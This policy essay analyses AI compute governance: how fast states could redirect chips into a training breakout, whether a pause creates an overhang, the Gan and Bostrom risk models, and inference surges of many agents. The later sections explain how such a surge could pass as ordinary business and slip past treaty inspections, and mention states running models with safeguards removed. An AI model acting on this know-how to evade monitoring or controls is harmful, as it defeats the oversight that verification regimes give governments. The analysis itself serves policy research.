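Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The upper ends of those ranges give a total of 16.5 million chip-days, which a million chips would provide in 16.5 days. OpenAI may therefore have already done this much work on one model, but with a tenth of the chips and over more than five months. The 17-day figure assumes that a run can use ten times as many chips as that without losing efficiency.

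It also leaves out preparation and testing, and repeating a run the size of Grok 4's might not produce a better model than the rival already had.

### What would lengthen the run

The most obvious difficulty is that the chips may be spread across several sites. The largest AI data center had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, but the size of the largest has doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI. A party with access to Colossus 2 could do the whole run at one site. Most others would have to link several sites, and the slower connections between them would leave chips idle. If utilization fell from 35% to 10% of peak, the run would take 58 days instead of 17.

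Rewiring a data center built for inference would add to the delay, since its owner would have to order and install switches and cables. Buying that equipment in advance would save time, but inspectors could find it.

Fleets also contain different kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes almost 4 million of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents to TPUs, Google's own chips. Software written for TPUs has to be rewritten for Nvidia's chips, and in a joint run the faster chips often sit idle until the slower ones finish. Anthropic already uses TPUs, Nvidia chips and Amazon's Trainium, so an experienced lab can work with several kinds, but it is still much easier to give each kind a separate job than to combine them in one run.

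China would find it harder than the United States to redirect compute. Nearly half of its legally imported compute is in H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million of them, with a combined peak speed equal to only 224,000 H100s. A training run would need almost seven H20s, and the connections between them, to match one H100. H20s compare much better with H100s at inference because they have fast memory.

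Chinese chips also have weaker software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. The article predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. They can train on Chinese chips when they have to, but at a higher cost. Engineers learning the software during a breakout could lose weeks, whereas a state that had trained permitted models on the same chips would have solved many of the problems beforehand.

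Cloud companies have also promised much of their compute to customers under long contracts, so a lab that wanted it would have to buy those customers out. Renting a million H100s for 16.5 days, or about 400 million chip-hours, would cost $0.8 billion at $2 per chip-hour, which is modest for a state. Displacing the existing customers would cost more, because services built on AI earn more than the rent and some customers would never return. The total cost could easily stop a company, but it would be unlikely to stop a government that expected a decisive lead.

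### How fast chips have moved so far

The clearest transfer of compute between rivals is Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 from xAI. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of Colossus 2. The agreement let Anthropic use a competitor's working data center without any new construction. It doesn't demonstrate a quick breakout, though, because Anthropic was using the site for inference rather than training.

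Installing new chips takes longer, but not always much longer. CoreWeave cut its installation time from three months to weeks in 2025. If other companies could match that, a government that hurried could bring many of the four to eight million undeployed H100-equivalents into use within one or two months, provided the buildings had power. The Colossus 1 site, where a determined owner was adding both power and chips, grew from about 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025.

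Restarting a prepared program is probably faster than either. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run over safety concerns. The run was still on hold on August 18, and OpenAI restarted it on August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). The technical work of restarting therefore took at most ten days from August 18, well under the one-month and two-month restarts that Gan considers.

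OpenAI's case is close to ideal for redirecting compute quickly, since it still had its engineers, software and plans. After a two-year pause, the engineers might have left and the chips might be serving customers. A country that wanted to deter cheating would have good reason to keep a restart team together and test it regularly, although its rival might see the tests as preparation for a breakout.

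A lab that uses its own research chips and has a training run ready could plausibly start within days and finish a run of Grok 4's size within a month. If a government has to collect the chips from several companies, a few months seems more realistic. The second estimate is much less certain, because none of these cases involved a large training run on hastily collected chips.

### What governments could order

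A government could override contracts that a company would have to buy out. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defense contracts ahead of other work, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, a few orders could cover a very large amount of it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the act to make developers report on their large training runs. An order that removed paying customers from a data center would go much further, and the companies could challenge it in court, though the chips might be reassigned before a judge ruled.

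The Chinese state already steers where data centers go. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes the state's East Data, West Computing project, which places data centers in western provinces to process data from the east. In 2023, a year into the project, China had 633 large data centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers. Influence over construction doesn't give the state a legal right to take over running chips, but China's 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law lets it requisition civilian resources after it orders mobilization. Informal pressure on companies might make a formal order unnecessary. Neither an order nor pressure would reach the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a single training run would be awkward to spread across hundreds of sites even if one authority controlled them all.

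Emergency powers can shorten negotiations over chips, but they can't supply a faster network or working software. They also make secrecy difficult, because cloud customers would lose service and thousands of employees would see the work change. A rival could learn of the order within days, long before the new cluster had finished any work. A government that wanted to hide a breakout would do better to use a lab's research chips, which no outside customer relies on, and keep its emergency powers for a program it was willing to reveal.

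### Limits on a longer build-up

A party that needs compute within a few weeks has to rely on chips that already exist, but new chips matter more over a year or longer. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips added in the next 12 months will have about 1.6 times the capacity of all the chips that exist today.

A government can't speed up that supply just by ordering more processors. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of an AI chip, and the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to its processor. Money may also become a limit. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If the leading labs come to use most of the world's compute, quadrupling it every year would require that spending to more than double annually.

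China's own production is far smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory that year, Epoch AI expects it to reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Imports could therefore matter more than Chinese factories for the next few years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so that many H200s would also provide more compute than China had in total at the end of 2025.

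Power limits both countries, but Chinese chips yield less compute from the same amount of power. A million H100-equivalents would need about 1.1 gigawatts for the computing equipment at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, and about 2.1 gigawatts at Horinger's. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. That would more than double the site's power needs and still leave it with less than half the compute of Colossus 1.

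## How quickly more training compute becomes capability, and what a pause stores up

A developer with four times as many chips can put four times the FLOP into a training run without lengthening it, but this doesn't make the model four times as useful or bring the next level of capability four times closer. The difference between added compute and added capability matters for any long agreement, because a common objection to pausing AI is that a pause only postpones progress and then releases it all at once.

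### The overhang argument

If governments ban the training of stronger models for five years while chips keep improving and accumulating, capability jumps when the ban ends, because developers can immediately train with far more compute than anyone has used before. Researchers then have less time to study each new generation of models, and society has less time to adapt, than if progress had been steady.

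*Cruxes for overhang*, a post by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, gives two conditions for this outcome. The first is that the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it. If the limit holds permanently, it doesn't matter what developers could have done without it. The second is that progress can catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

The AI Impacts post describes two simple models of progress after a pause. In the first, capability follows an underlying curve and developers return to it quickly once they resume work, which implies a full overhang. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a 12-month pause makes every later model 12 months late and there is no overhang. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but doesn't know where.

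One way to estimate it is to use the research elasticity from Gan's model of rival countries, which also appears in Gan's paper on pacing a leading lab, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. After a 12-month pause with compute doubling every six months, a lab has four times the compute but, at Gan's elasticity of one half, only twice the research speed. The pacing paper's formula for a pause then becomes

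2^(*t*/12) = 2^(*t*₀/12) + 1

where *t* is the month in which the paused lab reaches some level of capability, counting from the start of the pause, and *t*₀ is the month in which it would have got there without pausing. The 1 represents the year of missed research. It stays the same size while the lab does more research each year, so the delay shrinks. A year after restarting (*t* = 24), the lab is where it would have been at month 19, so it is five months behind. After another year it is a little over two months behind.

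The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Research elasticity | Research speed on restarting | Months behind, a year after restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (extra chips don't help) | 1× | 12 |
| 0.4 | 1.7× | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2× | 5 |
| 1 | 4× | 2 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which draws partly on interviews and surveys, assumes that ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5 times, an elasticity of 0.4. Both figures are judgments about normal conditions, and nobody has tested either in a pause. Slower chip growth would also reduce the effect. If a lab's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for all AI chips, an elasticity of 0.5 would make its research only 1.6 times as fast as before.

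These calculations assume that a paused lab loses only time. AI Impacts expects it to lose more, because developers learn from each run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a team that had completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Stronger models also speed up research, generate useful data, and attract customers, investors and staff. A pause interrupts these feedback loops, so a full return to the earlier trend is less likely. An agreement that leaves commercial AI running would interrupt them less, since companies would still have revenue, engineers and user data.

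### Precedents in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for the same pattern in other technologies. Many technologies depend on one important input, as AI depends on chips and fast cars depend on engines. If development of a technology stops while its input keeps improving, progress might jump when development resumes.

AI Impacts searched 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of them records of cost and production, which together provided several hundred graphs. It looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. A case counted only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery. The search also included technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

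AI Impacts found no good example of a technology catching up to its earlier trend after a pause. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work, but it also produced the jet engine. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very rapid progress followed. The record still didn't quite return to its earlier trend, and progress then stopped. Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but their pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three changes at once. For alcohol after Prohibition in the United States, AI Impacts couldn't find comparable costs, and people drank less afterward than before.

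In the comments, a reader suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. A treaty had restricted battleships, and the United States then built an enormous fleet during the Second World War. The author then found data in which the US Navy, and perhaps the Italian one, seemed to show an overhang, though the other great powers' navies did not. In that data, US tonnage rose nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

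The author later withdrew the data after talking to a naval history blogger. The figures mixed warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, and some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Even accurate tonnage would be weak evidence about overhang, because the United States would have built a large fleet for a war with Japan with or without an earlier treaty.

AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. But its search contains very few tests of this, because outside events rarely halt work on a technology and then let it resume without constraint. The absence of jumps in progress therefore mostly reflects an absence of such pauses. Chips may also matter more to AI than most inputs do to other technologies. A commenter on the AI Impacts post thinks other technologies are usually limited by research into the technology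 itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

AI Impacts suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, strict guidelines replaced scientists' 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments. A ban also drives away investors and talent, and it can reduce demand for the input, which slows the input's progress.

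All three reasons are weaker for an international limit on training that does not restrict commercial AI. Customers would keep paying for chips, and engineers would keep working on AI. A treaty can also collapse within days if one party withdraws, whereas domestic regulation usually takes much longer to undo.

### The experiments behind a training run

More chips are less useful to a developer that doesn't know what to train. Much of the compute for a new model goes into finding out, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They compared what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced their released models:

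| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the developers' final runs from the FLOP used, with ranges for chip rental prices and for the fraction of peak speed the chips reached. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because a single video model accounts for about 40% of its estimated training compute. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound.

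At a constant rental price, spending is proportional to chip-hours, so these shares give a rough idea of how long a whole program might take. A million H100-equivalents would finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about 17 days. If final runs used 9.6% of the program's chip time, as at OpenAI, the same chips would need about six months for the whole program, or about two and a half months at MiniMax's share. Some of the other work wouldn't be necessary in a breakout, because companies also spend research compute on long-term projects and on models they never release. Even so, a government that planned only for the final run could badly underestimate its breakout time.

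A company behind the frontier may need to experiment less than the leader, because it can read the leader's publications, hear rumors, train on the leader's outputs or learn that something is possible. It should therefore be able to put a larger share of its research compute into final runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, presumably as training data. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier and its share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

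If an agreement pauses the leader, a follower can try to match it by repeating an advance that has already been made. A leader that wants to go beyond its own best model has nobody to copy, so it is more likely to need the full set of experiments.

### Algorithms keep improving

A pause that stops large training runs may leave researchers free to find better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates of how fast this happens differ widely, mainly because they measure different things:

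| Reduction in compute per year | What the estimate measures | Combined with four times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| About 3-fold | Compute needed to predict text equally well, for language models up to 2023 | 12-fold |
| About 6-fold | Compute needed for the same overall performance on many benchmarks | 24-fold |
| 16- to 60-fold | Compute needed to match a capability that a leading model has already reached | 64- to 240-fold |

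The last column shows the gain in effective compute after a 12-month pause if algorithms improved at their usual pace throughout. The first two rows are the better guide for a leader trying to advance the frontier. The third row describes later developers catching up, and its high rates include whatever they gain by copying methods and learning from the leader's models. It therefore doesn't show that a leader could come out of a one-year pause with 240 times the effective compute for its next model.

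Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a real pause. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some methods are useful only at large scale. In the AI Futures Project's model, growth in compute for experiments accounts for roughly 70% of the current growth in research effort. If an agreement restricted those experiments as well as the final training runs, much less algorithmic progress would build up during the pause.

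A limit on compute might instead push researchers toward more efficient methods they had neglected while chips were plentiful. If those methods also worked at larger scale, developers could end up further ahead once the limit was lifted. AI Impacts is skeptical, because labs already have good reason to look for such methods. The effect would be hard to check for in advance, and because of it, counting chips alone could underestimate the progress that would follow a pause.

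### When a pause lowers or raises risk

Even a large overhang is a problem only if rapid progress is dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides the danger into two parts. State hazard is the risk per month of operating a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the risk of each advance to a stronger model, and it depends on the size of the advance, not how long it takes. A lab that moves quickly through the most dangerous levels therefore reduces its total state hazard without changing its total step hazard.

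At full speed, the paper's lab takes 18 months to go from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, and has a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI along the way. These figures come from the AI Futures Project. Other estimates of the risk are much lower, with surveys of AI researchers reporting medians of 5% to 10%.

Gan then considers a 12-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing, so that waiting can't make later models any safer. Compute keeps doubling every six months, and all the usual research resumes afterward. The change in total hazard is

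**(months paused × monthly state hazard of the current model) − state hazard avoided by faster progress afterward**

A one-year pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the total hazard, because the current model is still fairly safe. When research resumes, it goes twice as fast as it originally would have at that level. The lab then needs about 11 months for the remaining development instead of 18, which avoids 0.201 of state hazard. The probability of catastrophe, 1 − *e*^(−total hazard), therefore falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%.

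The later a 12-month pause begins, the more dangerous the model it keeps in operation, while the benefit of faster progress afterward hardly changes. The two effects are equal if the pause begins at month 12.8, and a later pause raises the risk.

In this model, the overhang makes an early pause safer, contrary to the usual objection. This result depends on the assumption that when research goes twice as fast, step hazard per month doubles but lasts half as long, so the total stays the same. If doubling the speed more than doubled the monthly hazard, perhaps because testers had to skip checks, catching up could add more risk than the pause avoided. Gan identifies this as the real overhang worry. No one has measured how hazard varies with speed, so the 12.8-month turning point illustrates a mechanism and shouldn't guide the timing of an actual pause.

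The same reasoning counts against slowing development without stopping it. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of a lab's compute would extend the 18 months to 30 and keep the lab at dangerous levels for longer. If safety research achieved nothing, this would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, lifting it could lead to explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress. People would also have had no chance to learn from living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, where governments could no longer control them.

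Bostrom favors moving quickly until a system with human-level general ability exists, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects each month of pause to achieve the most at that stage because researchers could test the actual system and use its abilities to help with safety work.

A short pause also stores up less compute. If compute doubles every six months, the fleet grows by about 40% during a three-month pause. That would increase research speed by 19%, assuming an elasticity of research speed to compute of one half.

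Gan's scenario seems to favor the opposite timing, but the two papers make different assumptions. In Gan's no-learning case, a dangerous model stays in operation throughout the pause and nobody learns how to make it safer. Bostrom would hold back full deployment, and he expects safety research to be very productive at that point. Gan also tests a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early does not apply to the final models. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month 9.2, but waiting lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%.

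Bostrom's preference for speed also depends on counting only the interests of people alive today, who will otherwise die of aging and disease. Many people would dispute that ethical view. In his simplest model, superintelligence raises their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 if all goes well, so launching it immediately is worthwhile unless the chance of killing everyone exceeds about 97%. Someone who also cared about future generations would have reason to wait much longer. The warning about overhang applies to any long pause in which chips keep accumulating, whether or not one shares his ethical view.

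### Ways to reduce the overhang

The most direct response is to limit chip production as well. *We need a hardware moratorium now* proposes halting all production and sale of new AI chips for training clusters, enforced through controls on chipmaking equipment and agreements with manufacturers. It argues that chip factories, unlike data centers, are hard to hide. But a halt limited to chips sold for training would leave a large gap, because a company could buy chips for inference and later use them for training. To prevent an overhang, the halt would have to cover chips sold for either purpose.

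A production limit would be slow to reverse. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. If governments kept factories from expanding during a pause, developers couldn't make up the missing chips soon after it ended. The limit would also keep the response window from shrinking as it does for Gan's rival countries. If the factories only stood idle, they could restart sooner.

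This option stops growth but leaves existing chips in place, so its effect depends heavily on when it begins. With one set of inputs, the AI Futures Project's model predicts that AI will first be able to fully automate coding in 2030. Stopping growth in compute for training and experiments at the start of 2027 would delay this to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 would delay this only to March 2031, since most of the necessary chips would already exist.

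Governments could also lift a limit in steps. AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance how a ceiling will end, and suggests either raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits of training runs. Suppose the largest permitted run stays at 10²⁶ FLOP for two years. Without the limit, the largest run would have doubled every six months, reaching 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If regulators then doubled the limit every three months, it would take another two years to catch up with the old trend. Developers and inspectors would have about three months with each new size of model before the next one. Gradual steps work for a planned ending but give little protection if the agreement collapses, since a party that has left can ignore them.

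Plan A needs such steps more than most proposals do because it lets the chip fleet grow. It also relies on using the time for safety research, which changes the results in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* far more than the speed of catching up does. The paper's baseline assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Under that assumption, a lab that paused for the first 12 months and moved its capability research compute to safety could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

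That result assumes the lab doesn't use its extra compute to catch up. After a year its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development schedule, 12 months late, with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest can serve customers or go to more safety research. If the lab put all its compute into safety research for the first year, and all its spare compute after that, the risk would fall to 2%. Customers would get nothing until month 30, and over five years they would lose 13% of the value of the service.

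The figure of 8.3% is fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, since nobody has measured how much safety research reduces catastrophic risk. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the fitted value, no policy in the model could both keep the hazard below about 5% a month and reach every level of capability within a year of when full-speed development would reach it. Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if researchers hadn't solved the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks the problem is probably solvable but doesn't expect anyone to solve it in time, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

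A lab that resumed slowly would also have to keep most of its compute away from capability research while its rivals watched for signs of cheating. Gan notes that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research than training is from inference. A rival might therefore have no reliable way to confirm that seven-eighths of a large fleet was really doing safety work.

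## What more inference compute adds without new training

A lab that obeys a limit on training can still do more with its existing models by giving each task more computation or running more copies at once. Neither changes the model's parameters, so neither counts as training. Even inspectors who could perfectly distinguish training from inference would find no violation.

### More computation per task

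Current models work through a hard problem in text before they answer. More compute lets a model try more approaches, check its steps and start again. Its operator can also run many separate attempts and keep any that succeed, which works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

Mathematics has this property, because software can check a proof written in the programming language Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogs Erdős's problems, chose them for their significance and difficulty. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. Four other leading models solved none.

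Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, most with larger budgets and some with a different setup. Across all attempts it solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run, and solved two and a half times as many problems. The successful attempts cost at most $5,400. Nearly all the rest of the money went to the other 63 problems, which 172 attempts failed to solve.

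Repeated attempts help a great deal with some problems and hardly at all with others. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one third, as the results for problems 548 and 571 suggest, at least one of three attempts will succeed 70% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 98% of the time. For the unsolved problems, *p* is probably below 2% on average, since at 2% all 172 attempts would fail only about 3% of the time. If *p* were 1% and each attempt cost $1,000, which is roughly the average here, each further solution would cost about $100,000.

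A cost of $220,000 would deter most mathematicians, but not a government. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum rents a million H100-equivalents for less than seven minutes. The experiment therefore shows diminishing returns at a small scale and provides little evidence about what a whole fleet could do. Epoch AI leaves a systematic test of larger budgets and more attempts to future work.

Some of the failures may also come from the test's format. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Astra may have had the right idea for some problems and run out of money before it could write a proof that Lean would accept.

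Extra chips also can't make one long line of reasoning arbitrarily fast, because a model writes its output one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. At 35 tokens per second, ten million tokens take more than three days. Giving each user a larger share of the chips raises the speed somewhat, but a government short on time would gain more by running many lines of reasoning in parallel.

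### More copies at once

Running another copy of a model takes less hardware than running the first, because the copies are separate conversations that share one set of parameters. To produce a token, the chips have to read those parameters from memory, and one reading can serve hundreds of users. Each conversation does need its own memory for the text it is working with, and an agent on a long task may need enough to hold a whole code base.

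At the end of 2025, the world had 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of its AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that these chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at a total of 20 billion tokens per second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. At 35 tokens per second per agent, the lower figure is enough for about 14 million agents, or four per chip. A single data center with 100,000 of these chips could run about 400,000 agents.

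The output of so many agents depends on how well the work can be divided. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings in a forum. After 800 hours of combined work, or about four days each, they had closed 97% of a measured performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At that price, 100,000 agents would cost $54 million a day.

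This is a single result from the company that sells the model, and the agents had a score they could use to check whether they were improving. Other work with a clear test should also divide well among agents. Agents searching for security flaws can each take a different part of a program, and a working attack confirms that a flaw is real. Agents can also rerun published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which a model is given a paper's code and data and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test 15 months later.

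Most projects also have steps that copies can't share. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *n* copies speed up the whole project by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *n*)

Under Amdahl's law, if human review and decisions take up a fifth of the time on a software project, nine copies of an AI model make it about 3.5 times as fast as one copy would, and a million copies can't make it more than five times as fast. Human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A government in a crisis could skip the review and accept more errors.

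Laboratory work is harder to speed up, because cells take time to grow and someone has to run the equipment. AI research falls in between. Agents can design a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but running them takes chips, some of which the agents are already using. Other fields are limited by feedback, since generating a hundred thousand war plans helps little if a general can't tell which is best. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, points out in eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* that mathematics gives right-or-wrong answers, whereas cancer research and military strategy mostly do not.

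A state can run many copies of an AI model without the help of a leading AI company. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run the models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

### Why inference capacity is growing faster than compute

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents per unit of compute therefore grew about 1.8-fold.

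Epoch AI's index measures how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. The Russian technology site iXBT explains the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each request in the index has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. A chip's score therefore depends on the size and speed of its memory, its connections to other chips and how well it handles low-precision numbers, as well as its peak speed.

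The index leaves out software, so its 4.6-fold growth comes from more and better chips, above all Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only 50% of its peak compute. Per H100-equivalent, Blackwell chips can therefore run about 2.7 times as many agents as the other chips in use. A treaty that counted only H100-equivalents would miss this difference.

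Newer chips' advantage is largest for long tasks. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200. On shorter requests, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured 2,181 tokens per second from a B300, which is closely related to the GB300, and 867 from an H200, a ratio of 2.5. Actual performance can also fall well short of the index. When Epoch AI checked its predictions against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of the predicted throughput.

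The gap may narrow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, but total capacity had been growing faster than that. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation to improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, far less than the previous eightfold improvement.

If an agreement stopped chip production, a frozen fleet would get none of these hardware gains, but it would still benefit from better software. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Most large providers probably use it already, so it would add little during a future pause. In *NVIDIA Sets New MLPerf Inference Records*, Nvidia credits software for a 2.77-fold improvement in how fast GB300 systems served one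 model between two rounds of an industry benchmark. That is a manufacturer's claim about a new chip, and programmers have had years to tune the software for older ones. Still, if software doubled output, a lab could run twice as many agents without adding any chips that inspectors could count.

### A surge that looks like business

A training run of Grok 4's size takes weeks even on a million H100-equivalents, and it produces nothing useful until late in the run. A surge in inference could start within hours, because chips that serve customers already have the model in memory. The operator only has to turn customers away and give the agents their instructions. If a lab normally used 5% of its fleet for its own agents and half for customers, switching the customer half to its own use would let it run 11 times as many agents.

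Outsiders would have trouble recognizing this because agent use is already growing quickly. Agent traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that connects developers to hundreds of models, grew 37-fold between early February and November 2026, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited in Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence*. Menlo owns part of OpenRouter, and one platform may not represent the market. But Epoch AI also found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, ordinary growth would produce an 11-fold increase in about three and a half months.

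Customers would notice slower service or tighter usage limits, but they already see both. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the interviewer tells the policy expert Lennart Heim that developers take such limits as a sign of scarce compute. A rival intelligence agency that saw a lab cut its customers' access could therefore attribute the cut to an ordinary compute shortage.

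Inspections may not catch a surge in time for anyone to respond. If agents could break into a rival's networks in three days, a monthly visit would come too late, and even continuous monitoring might show only that a data center was busy. Aarne and Petrie's worry about a brief, decisive burst of forbidden computing applies even more to permitted computing, because it wouldn't set off an alarm.

The rival can respond just as quickly, though, by starting its own agents within hours, whereas Gan's leader may need a month or two to restart a paused research program. Either side can also stop and return the chips to customers the same day, so a government that reacted to a false alarm would lose some revenue and goodwill but wouldn't be committed to anything. This makes a surge easier to call off than the mobilizations of 1914. But even after stopping its agents, a government would still have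 any files they had stolen and know about any security flaws they had found.

### How far an existing model can go

Some tasks are beyond a model at any inference budget, which is the main argument that surges in inference matter less than breakouts in training. The Erdős results give this argument some support. Four models spent as much per problem as Astra did and solved nothing, so at that budget the choice of model mattered more than anything else. On this view, a country that only runs more copies of its existing models will lose to one that trains a better model.

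Nobody knows a model's limit in advance. Before Astra's release, OpenAI published ten mathematical results that the model had produced. According to eWeek, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed that the public model Claude Fable then reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, without internet access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a similar claim that both Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol had proved one of the results in ordinary chat windows. If these claims are true, the models could already prove some of the results before anyone asked them to. However, the claims come from informal tests, and a model's task is easier when its user already knows which problems can be solved.

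AI has solved some of the Erdős problems that Astra failed to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Some of that progress may come from a better model rather than more inference compute.

A surge can also be dangerous without exceeding the model's limit. One agent that can find a serious flaw in a power company's software is a problem for that company, but 100,000 such agents searching every utility in a country at once could be a military threat. There is little sign of such harm so far. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But a survey of the public is weak evidence about what a government could do with a model whose safeguards it had removed.

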